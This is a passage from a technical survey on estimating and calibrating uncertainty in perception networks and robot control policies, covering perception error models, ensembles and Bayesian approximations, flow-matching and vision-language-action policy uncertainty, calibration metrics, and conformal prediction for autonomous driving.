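Simulating every pixel takes a lot of computation, and the planner never uses the pixels directly. A perception error model instead takes the true list of objects from a simulator and returns a list with realistic errors from both the sensor and the network. *CoPEM* (2022) defines such a model by a set of conditions. Each condition has a rule for whether the system detects an object and a distribution for the errors in the object's position and other properties. For a system that only classifies, a confusion matrix, which tabulates true against reported classes, can serve the same purpose.

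In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of perception error to public data. They replayed 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and matched its output to hand-labelled objects. They divided the car's surroundings into 30° sectors and rings 10 m deep, with four levels of visibility for partly hidden objects. Each combination of sector, ring and visibility level has its own detection model and a normal distribution for errors in distance and angle. For combinations with few examples, they drew on neighbouring combinations.

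Detection follows a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of seeing an object depends on whether the system saw it in the previous step, so misses can persist. Suppose a system running at ten frames a second misses an object in 20% of frames. If misses are independent, the average gap lasts 1.25 frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.7 m before the object reappears. If a missed object has a 90% chance of being missed again in the next frame, the overall miss rate can still be 20%, but the average gap lasts ten frames, and the car travels 14 m.

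The researchers built three models, one for a camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They ran each model 500 times in each of three simulated scenarios. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, which the researchers considered as serious as a collision. The other two cars never did, though with 500 runs each, their true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The camera's position estimates were so poor that the planner did not identify the danger. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other setups did.

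This model only alters real objects, so it cannot represent false detections of objects that aren't there. It also treats each object separately, so it cannot represent glare that hides everything in one direction. Because it merges sensor and network errors, an engineer who adds a separate estimate of model uncertainty may count the same error twice. The model is also difficult to validate. Piazzoni and colleagues note that a full test would compare the simulated car's behaviour with that of a physical one.

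Random misses can poorly represent the errors of a real perception system. In *PRISM* (2026), a simulated robot completed 74% of 45 tasks with perfect perception and 64% when it randomly missed 40% of objects. With a real vision-language model as its perception, it completed 62%. *PRISM* attributes this drop to systematic errors, which would occur if, for example, the model overlooked the same object every time. However, the difference between 64% and 62% is only about one task.

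### Noise and faults

A sensor that is working as designed still has noise and bias, including in fog. A fault is a change in the sensor itself, such as a cracked lens, a loose connector or a frozen image. Khan and colleagues list faults as a source of uncertainty separate from sensing. Mud on the lens is a borderline case because the camera still works, but the error remains until someone cleans the lens.

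Treating faults as noise gives an inaccurate description of both. Suppose a distance sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and a loose connector adds 10 m to one reading in a thousand. The standard deviation of all the errors together is 0.33 m. A normal distribution with that spread makes ordinary errors about three times too large, yet gives a 10 m error almost no probability. Faults can also reduce the scatter of the readings. A frozen camera keeps returning the same image, so judged by scatter alone it would seem better than any working camera.

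To distinguish faults from noise, an engineer can inspect the largest errors one by one and plot them by time and by device. Faults tend to cluster in one device or one period, whereas noise is spread across all sensors. Suspiciously small variation should be checked too, ideally against a second sensor. The engineer can then give each fault its own state in the model, with a rate at which it begins and a typical duration. These rates have to come from maintenance records or long-term tests, because a few hours of calibration will probably contain no faults. Fault injection, which introduces such faults on purpose, shows how they affect the system.

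## Estimating the model's own uncertainty

The integral for the command's distribution also requires p(w | D), which describes how plausible each setting of the network's weights is given the training data. A network has thousands to billions of weights, too many to compute this distribution exactly. Engineers replace it with something simpler, such as a few trained networks, a simple distribution around one network's weights, or a measure of how unfamiliar the input is.

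### The main methods

The cheapest change is to give the network a second output. Besides its estimate μ, it outputs a variance σ², and training minimises the average of

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²,

where y is the true value. A large σ² shrinks the penalty for an error but raises the second term, so the best variance for a type of image is the average squared error on such images. The network learns this only for images like those in training. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which the variance was unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, often staying constant. The loss can also hold back learning. It divides the pull on μ by σ², so an example with twice the standard deviation has a quarter of the influence, and the network may never learn a difficult road.

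A deep ensemble consists of M such networks. Engineers train them on the same data from different random starting weights, then run all of them on every image. The combined estimate is the mean μ̄, and its variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first sum is the noise the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement, which serves as the model uncertainty. Suppose five lane networks put the car at 0.12, 0.24, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.48 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.16 m. The mean is 0.30 m, the disagreement is 0.12 m and the total uncertainty is 0.2 m, as in the original lane example. With only five networks, the 0.12 m is itself uncertain by about a third. The networks can also all make the same mistake. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists errors in a network's structure among the main sources of uncertainty,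 and disagreement among five networks with the same structure cannot reveal those errors.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Engineers leave it on during operation and run the same image T times. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which deals with optical pulse signals, combines the T results with the same variance formula as an ensemble. A single linear layer shows the weakness of the method. With dropout rate p, weights wᵢ and inputs xᵢ, the variance of the output is

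p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

This expression does not include the amount of training data. Training on ten times as many images might barely change the weights, and therefore the estimated uncertainty, even though the real model uncertainty would have shrunk.

Variational inference learns a distribution q(w) over the weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)).

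The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much q differs from the distribution p(w) assumed before training. Engineers then sample weights from q and run the network with each sample. Because q leaves out correlations between weights, it tends to be too narrow. For two normally distributed weights with a correlation of 0.9, the fitted standard deviations are √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 times the true ones.

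The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network, with a covariance Σ equal to the inverse of the loss function's curvature. The variance is therefore small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where it is flat. Most users apply the method only to the last layer, because the full curvature takes too much computation. If φ is the vector of inputs to that layer, the variance of a single output is φᵀΣφ, which can be computed without sampling. The approximation covers only weights near one solution, and the last-layer version cannot respond to information that earlier layers have discarded.

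Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling from p(w | D). It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a surface of height −log p(w | D), gives the ball a random momentum r and follows its path in small steps. It accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where H = −log p(w | D) + ½rᵀr and ΔH is the change in H along the path. Each step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so researchers mainly use the method on small networks, as a reference for other methods. The samples may stay in one region of the weights for a long time.

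Some methods leave the weights alone and measure familiarity. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare the network's internal representation z of an observation with its representations Z of the training observations:

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, K contains the similarities among the training observations, and λ is a small constant. The result rises from near 0 beside a training example to near 1 far from all training data. The estimate fails if the network gives very different scenes nearly the same representation. It is also only a ranking with no physical unit, so an engineer must use test errors to convert it into a spread in metres before propagating it.

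An evidential network expresses how familiar an input is through pseudo-counts αₖ, one for each of K classes, with sum S. The probability of class k is αₖ/S, and K/S measures the lack of evidence. Counts of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give every class a probability of one third, but K/S is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, whose uncertainty has an exact formula (*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, 2025). However, training data do not determine the counts for unfamiliar inputs, so those counts depend on how the designer set up the loss.

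| Method | Extra work in training | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Variance output | Changed loss | One pass |
| Deep ensemble | M trainings in place of one | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already uses dropout | Often 10 to 50 passes |
| Variational inference | Longer training, about twice the parameters | Often 10 to 50 passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | One pass over training data | About one pass |
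| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Often thousands of passes over training data | One pass per stored sample |
| Feature distance | One pass over training data | About one pass |
| Evidential network | Changed loss | One pass |

### Controllers that sample their actions

Many current controllers output a distribution over commands, but its spread may not reflect how much the model doesn't know. A policy trained by reinforcement learning often outputs a normal distribution so that the robot tries alternatives during training. According to *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned variance covers only data uncertainty, and such policies are often overconfident under distribution shift. *EUBRL* (2025) instead estimates the model's ignorance from the disagreement between plausible models of how the surroundings respond and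 what rewards they give.

Diffusion and flow-matching policies sample a whole sequence of actions at once. A flow-matching policy, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes it, starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards an action sequence:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1/T) v(xᵢ, tᵢ, o),

where o is the observation, v a velocity that the network computes, and T the number of steps, often ten. Different starting noise gives a different sequence. Designers want this variety. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a simulated agent stood between equally good goals in opposite directions. The diffusion policy headed for one or the other, while a policy with a normal distribution averaged them and hardly moved.

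Suppose drivers in the training data passed a traffic cone half a metre to the left or to the right, equally often. Two well-trained networks both reproduce this even split, so each has a spread of 0.5 m and they agree completely. On a snow-covered road that neither network has seen, one always passes half a metre to the left and the other half a metre to the right. Their combined actions have the same distribution as before, but each network now has zero spread, and the 0.5 m comes entirely from disagreement between them. In this example, the spread of a single network's actions is therefore large where the network is competent and zero where it is guessing.

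Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, turned this into a measurement by comparing the velocities of two policies at the same points. For ideal flows, they proved that

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds,

where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. The integral is zero if both policies have the same even split. The researchers tested three robot policies on ten long household tasks in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark. The rank correlation between low uncertainty and task success was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. For the entropy of one policy's sampled actions, it was only 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29.

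These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Keller and colleagues repeated the test with one policy, SmolVLA, and found correlations of 0.75 for the velocity comparison and 0.77 for a feature-distance score, but the number of training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. A high correlation may therefore reflect little more than which tasks the training covered. Within a task, the velocity comparison barely predicted which starting positions would lead to failure. Its AUROC, the probability that a failure gets a higher score than a success, was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The best feature score reached 0.61. Randomness between runs explains part of this weak performance, since 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeats from the same starting position.

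Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) ran one such model, π0.5, with slightly altered weights and the same starting noise, then with unaltered weights and new noise. Across 6,000 simulated runs in changed surroundings, the variance from altered weights predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.814 for new noise. But an entropy score, also computed from the new-noise samples, averaged 0.843 and beat altered weights in 6 of the 12 test suites. How a score summarises the samples may therefore matter as much as what varies between them. The size of the alteration also matters, since in tuning runs on a real robot the AUROC was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.40 at a strength of 0.3.

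Lee and Har keep each set of altered weights for a whole run, as propagation through a closed loop requires. The weights must also stay fixed while the policy computes a single action sequence. Suppose an error in the weights changes the velocity by a random amount with variance σ². If that error stays fixed over T steps of length 1/T, the final action also has variance σ². If every step draws a new error, the variance is only T(σ/T)² = σ²/T. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that an earlier method, BayesDiff, underestimates the variance in this way. In three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of the variance across thousands of sampled networks. Their own method, which tracks the correlation between the weights and the developing action, came within 0.2% of that variance. The sampled networks came from a last-layer Laplace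 approximation, so the match does not test the approximation. With ordinary last-layer features, the uncertainty hardly changed when the researchers made the robot's instructions vaguer. It did rise once they added image and instruction features that the model had already computed.

Other methods use a single policy and a single sample. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) trains the network to also output a variance for its velocity, then propagates that variance to the final sample. The method in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra training. If only one action is right, the path from noise to action is a straight line at constant speed, so the method scores uncertainty by adding up the changes in velocity along the path and dividing by the average speed. The score rises in unfamiliar scenes because paths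 bend there, but paths also bend when several actions are valid, for example when a gripper could close now or a moment later. Plots of many paths show the difference, with clusters when several actions are valid and wide scatter when the scene is unfamiliar.

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures only the ambiguity around the path that the policy is generating. Once that path is set to pass to the left of the cone, the option of passing on the right should add little to the measured uncertainty. This removes some of the spread due to good alternatives, but a policy that is confidently wrong could still get a low uncertainty score.

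Some vision-language-action models output actions as tokens, each standing for a small range of one movement. The model gives every token a probability, so an engineer can calculate the entropy without repeated sampling. But entropy ignores the distance between tokens. An even split between two ranges has an entropy of one bit, whether the ranges are a millimetre apart or correspond to swerving left and swerving right. The probabilities also come from a single set of weights. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes averaging the confidence over several wordings of the instruction, which makes the confidence less dependent on wording but still uses the same weights.

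### The dispute over splitting uncertainty in two

For a choice between classes, such as braking or driving on, the usual split of an ensemble's uncertainty is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I,

where H is entropy, pₘ the probabilities from network m, and p̄ their average. The average entropy counts as aleatoric. The remainder I, the mutual information between the decision and the choice of network, counts as epistemic. For a continuous command, the ensemble's variance formula makes the same division. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies a variance split to class probabilities too, partly because mutual information is not at its largest under complete ignorance.

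Definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty conflict, as Kirchhof and colleagues argue. Suppose that after training, only two models of an oncoming car remain plausible: it always turns, or it never does. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but near its minimum if it means the number of plausible models. Researchers also disagree about the error that comes from choosing the wrong type of model, such as a straight line for curved data. Some call it aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it, while others call it epistemic because a curved model would.

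In practice, estimates of model uncertainty and of noise in the data often rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found no method that separated them on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Kirchhof and colleagues give the rank correlations in that study as between 0.8 and 0.999. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for a variational network. Some correlation is expected, because noisy situations such as heavy rain are often rare in the training data too. But at 0.999 the two estimates rank inputs almost identically, so there is no point in calculating both.

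Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are linked partly by arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two values. With N networks, the values constrain each other when the aleatoric part is below log(2)/N, which is 0.14 for five networks. If four networks give a 100% chance that a car should drive on, and a fifth gives braking a 10% chance, the total entropy is 0.098, of which 0.065 counts as aleatoric. Two thirds of the uncertainty is then labelled irreducible, although four of the five networks' predictions contain no uncertainty. In image tests by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and larger ensembles raised it.

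Defenders of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty reply that the two estimates only have to support different decisions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network on prediction errors and another on ambiguity in the labels, which greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its epistemic estimate tracked errors and its aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguous inputs. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports weaker correlations between the estimates than the standard variance loss for regression produces. However, training on label ambiguity requires several people to judge the same example, and robot recordings usually contain one driver or operator per scene.

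Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful for choosing training data, and the robotics results support them to some extent. In the LIBERO study by Keller and colleagues, SmolVLA succeeded in 54.7% of runs after 75 random requests for demonstrations, compared with 61.9% when velocity disagreement guided the requests and 65.7% when feature distance did. It is less clear that a score must separate model uncertainty from the spread among good alternative actions. Römer and colleagues also tried a cruder score that mixes the two, the distance between actions sampled independently from two policies. With their largest policy, it led to 71.6% success, against 74.8% for velocity disagreement, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated experiments.

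For propagation, it matters more whether an error persists through a rollout, as the disagreement within an ensemble does.

### Choosing a method

An engineer who can train the controller and has a small network should usually start with an ensemble of about five networks. For large pre-trained models, Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one base model twice with the data in a different order, which takes less computation but probably gives networks that differ less. If retraining is impossible but the weights and training data are available, the engineer can use a last-layer Laplace approximation or a feature distance. An engineer who has only the weights can still apply random alterations to the network, but choosing their strength requires some test runs, including failures. If the supplier provides only commands, the engineer can measure only the spread of sampled actions, which is not a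 measure of model uncertainty.

In an offline assessment, a simulated car can wait for fifty passes per image, but a moving robot has limited time to estimate uncertainty. Reported times vary widely. Römer and colleagues started from about 170 ms per decision; using two policies added 89 ms, and altering the weights added 29 ms. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that every method they timed took at least half a second. In the study by Keller and colleagues, the velocity comparison works out to 4.7 seconds per starting situation and the faster feature score to 0.1 seconds. The policies, hardware and numbers of samples differed, so an engineer should time a method on the actual machine. Policies that output ten or more actions at once allow more time, because they need a new estimate only once per sequence.

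When several methods are equally practical, the choice between them may depend on the kind of shift expected. Feature distances suit changes in appearance. In a real-robot test where Lee and Har replaced a green cup with a black one, a feature-novelty score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for altered weights. In simulation, the AUROC for the same type of score ranged from 0.542 to 0.968, because a scene can look new and still be easy. Scoring each input separately can also show which input changed. In tests by Keller and colleagues, a score for the instruction detected every strong rewording, while the camera scores stayed at chance. Where several actions are often valid, disagreement between networks is a safer measure of uncertainty than the spread of one network's samples. None of these methods can detect a shift that leaves the sensor readings looking familiar,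 such as worn tyres or a heavier load, so the assessor has to represent it in the model of the vehicle.

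## Checking stated uncertainty against real errors

An uncertainty estimate is a prediction, so an engineer can test it before relying on it. The test needs examples with known true values that were not used in training, because a network's errors on its training images are usually smaller than its errors on new ones. Overconfidence is common, and Gawlikowski and colleagues note that deeper networks tend to assign too much probability to their first choice.

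### Coverage, calibration error and sharpness

Interval coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the lane network gives 100 estimates with 90% intervals, and 78 of the intervals contain the car's true offset. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each interval had a 90% chance of containing the offset, a result of 78 or lower would occur about once in 3,000 such tests.

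For normally distributed errors, a 90% interval should extend 1.645 standard deviations to each side. An interval with 78% coverage extends only 1.23 standard deviations, so the stated standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.34. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the actual value is about 0.27 m, and the chance of touching the parked truck is about 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 10.

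This reasoning treats the 100 errors as independent. Since some errors persist from frame to frame, one image from each of 100 drives is a far better test than 100 consecutive frames.

Expected calibration error (ECE) covers many probability levels at once. For a continuous quantity, the engineer chooses m levels pⱼ and counts the share p̂ⱼ of true values that fall below the predicted pⱼ quantile. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) gives the usual formula:

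ECE = (1/m) Σ |p̂ⱼ − pⱼ|.

The ECE can be small even when the tails are poorly calibrated. With nine levels from 10% to 90%, the lane network above would have an ECE of 0.046, although its 90% intervals miss more than twice as often as they should. A wrong width causes little error at levels near 50%, and including those levels lowers the average.

For a network that chooses between classes, expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The engineer sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. If a detector is 95% confident about 60 images and right on 51, the gap is 0.10. If it is 70% confident about another 40 and right on 30, the gap is 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues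 (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets. They also report the Brier score, which needs no bins and is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to the true value. For a normal distribution, it equals the loss used to train a variance output, apart from a constant. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true distribution. It penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. For a normal distribution, predicting half the true standard deviation raises the average score by 0.81, while predicting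 double raises it by 0.32. An error of ten predicted standard deviations adds 50, so one frozen camera image can determine which of two models scores better.

Sharpness describes how narrow the predictions are. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) measures it by the predicted variance. It needs a separate measure because a useless model can be calibrated. If one scene in ten contains a stopped vehicle, a detector that outputs 10% for every scene is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to brake. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits the mean squared error of a forecast f of an event Y into three parts:

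E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | f]) + E[(f − E[Y | f])²].

The first is the event's own variability, which is 0.09 in this example. The second is sharpness, which lowers the error, and the third is miscalibration, which raises it. The constant detector has zero sharpness and zero miscalibration, so its error stays at 0.09. A perfect detector has a sharpness of 0.09 and no error. The usual aim is therefore the sharpest adequately calibrated model.

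### Right on average and wrong in every condition

An average over all test images can hide large errors in opposite directions. Here is a made-up test of 90% intervals from a lane network:

| Condition | Images | Intervals containing the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Fog | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall coverage exactly matches the stated level, but the intervals are too wide in clear weather, so the planner leaves more room than it needs. In fog, the intervals miss the true value three times as often as stated, and the planner leaves too little room.

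The strictest remedy, which *Uncertainty Toolbox* describes as adversarial group calibration, requires correct average calibration within every possible subset of the inputs, which no finite test can establish. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) also tests known, interpretable groups and the overlap of any two. For a car, one such overlap might be fog at night. Small groups give imprecise estimates. With 20 images, the standard error of a 90% coverage figure is about 7 percentage points, so it makes sense to pick a few groups that matter to the task and collect enough images of each.

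Engineers can also group predictions by their stated uncertainty and compare the root of the average stated variance with the root mean squared error in each bin, as *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) does. This reveals a network that is overconfident only when its stated uncertainty is low. But a model still passes this check if it gives every input the same uncertainty, equal to its average error.

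### Rescaling the uncertainty

The simplest repair multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor s, which the engineer calculates from N held-out examples:

s² = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ².

For the network with 78% coverage, s would be about 1.34. Temperature scaling is the equivalent for classifiers. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before they are converted to probabilities, and the engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out data. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the higher-scoring class has a probability of 98% without scaling and 88% with T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the decision changes only if it depends on the confidence.

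A single scaling factor s cannot correct stated uncertainty that is too small in some conditions and too large in others. In the fog example, overall coverage is already right, so s would probably be close to 1 and coverage in fog would stay at 70%.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency, but never gives a higher stated probability a lower corrected one. Suppose predictions stated at 70% are right 72% of the time, and an equal number stated at 80% are right 68% of the time. The method merges the two groups and gives both 70%. For continuous quantities, it corrects the quantile levels in the same way. *CRUDE* (2020) discusses critics who found that such recalibration tends to overfit, and that after it, uncertainties can count as calibrated even when they have no relation to the true ones. The engineer should therefore check the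 corrected model, including its sharpness, on a third dataset separate from the training and calibration sets.

### Split conformal prediction

Rescaling offers no guarantee about the next prediction. Split conformal prediction does, without assuming a normal distribution or a good network. The engineer sets aside N examples, calculates the absolute error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The bound for the next error is the one with rank

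k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the tolerated probability of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up.

If the next error and the N held-out errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. Ignoring ties, it stays within the bound if its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(N + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out errors and α = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. At least 19 held-out errors are necessary for a 95% bound, because with fewer, k would be larger than N.

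The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors, the coverage of any one bound varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The basic bound has the same width for every image. To get narrower intervals on easy images, the engineer can divide each error by the network's stated standard deviation for that image before sorting, then multiply the resulting bound by the stated standard deviation for each new image.

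Nor does the guarantee hold separately in each condition. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested this with a fixed object detector and a budget of 20% missed objects. They used conformal risk control, an extension that limits an average loss, here the fraction of objects missed. It selects the highest confidence threshold for which

(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2,

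where R is the average fraction missed on n calibration images. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. On real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow, one threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the figure between 18.8% and 19.4% everywhere, at a cost of 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. They require the car to know which weather it is in, however, and the researchers' own camera-based weather estimators failed to isolate fog.

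### Covering a whole run

An error bound that holds for one image with 95% probability may not hold for every image in a run with that probability. Suppose an engineer wants the bounds to hold with 95% probability at all 50 steps of a run, which lasts five seconds at ten images a second. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes the simple approach of splitting the risk evenly across the steps. Each step gets a miss probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001, so its bound must hold with 99.9% probability. The rank formula then needs at least 999 calibration runs, and with exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error seen at that step. These bounds are usually too wide, because adding up the risks counts a persistent error again at every step.

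An approach that needs less data reduces each run to one number, its largest error. The conformal rule then applies to runs instead of steps, so 19 runs suffice for a 95% bound, and errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. However, the bound has to cover the worst moment of a run, so it is often wider than needed at other steps. Dividing the error at each step by its typical size before taking the largest reduces this excess width, and Geng and colleagues let the bound vary with the vehicle's state.

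### When the controller changes what it sees

Exchangeability fails if the calibration data come from clear days and the car drives in fog. It can also fail on the same road in the same weather, because the controller's commands affect what the sensors measure next. An engineer might calibrate the lane network on recordings of a human driver who keeps close to the centre. The learned controller drifts further out, where the camera sees the markings at angles that are rare in those recordings, and the errors there may be larger. Widening the bound would not solve this, because the controller would respond by driving differently again.

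*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) simulated this circular dependence with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from the car. The target was 90% coverage of the pedestrian's path over 50 steps. When the researchers calibrated the bound only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because each new bound described the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan.

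The solution adds a margin to the recalibrated bound. This margin is the largest change in the car's commands multiplied by a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can respond. With it, coverage stayed at the target, and the final bound was about 0.78 m, compared with 0.54 m for the fixed bound. The method needs a first plan that is already safe and a trustworthy limit on the pedestrian's response. The collapse without the margin was partly a result of the experiment's design, since the researchers deliberately used a forecast that ignored the pedestrian's reaction. In a second simulation, with quadcopters trained to avoid each other, recalibration without the margin caused no collapse, probably because the other aircraft hardly changed their behaviour.

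### Calibration after conditions change

Recalibration fitted on clean data does little once conditions have changed much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, fitted temperature scaling on clear images and then added clouds. The calibration error of one group of models was 0.400 without recalibration and 0.403 with it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration helps under mild image corruption, but loses its effect as the corruption increases and can eventually be worse than none. This could happen if a network is underconfident on clean images, because recalibration would then raise its confidence everywhere, including where it is wrong.

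The detector in Taylor and colleagues' study shows the same problem on the road. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the output nearly useless to a planner. Between 11% and 18% of objects did not appear in the detector's output at any threshold, so no recalibration could have met a much stricter limit.

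Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different population. For single networks, calibration under shift improved most when they added unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, equal in number to about a tenth of the set. Ordinary temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration in the original conditions. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, and worked best when the researchers rescaled each network before combining them, but adding the texture pictures often made ensembles worse. None of the eight tasks involved control, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a steering network.

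### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the bound as errors come in. At each step k it uses a working miss probability αₖ, then updates it:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ),

where eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% whatever the data do. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row push αₖ below zero. The interval then includes every possible value, and a planner that uses it can only stop.

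The method needs the true value after each prediction. This is available for forecasts, because a second later the car's sensors can detect where the pedestrian went, but the true lane offset is available only if a more accurate sensor measures it. The method also guarantees only the long-run average miss rate, so all the misses may occur in the same patch of fog.

In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) adjust the bound itself instead of αₖ. For a constant step size η and errors no larger than B, the coverage after K steps differs from the target by at most (B + η)/(ηK). With B = 1 m and η = 0.05 m, the difference can be up to 21 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.2 points after 10,000. In their simulated five-second quadcopter flight, the bound on the disturbance held 98.77% of the time against a target of 90%.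 With a conventional disturbance observer, the bound held 50% of the time and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. The long-run guarantee can hardly explain the method's result in so short a flight, because the method keeps a separate bound for each of ten staggered predictions, and each bound gets only about nine updates in five seconds.

The standard update counts a near miss the same as a crash. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies eₖ by 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the safety violation and β is a weight. On MountainCar, a simulated control benchmark, violations over 10,000 steps fell from 5.98% to 1.53% with α = 0.1. Much of this gain may come from greater caution, since the standard method with α = 0.01 had even fewer violations (0.89%) and a slightly better task score.

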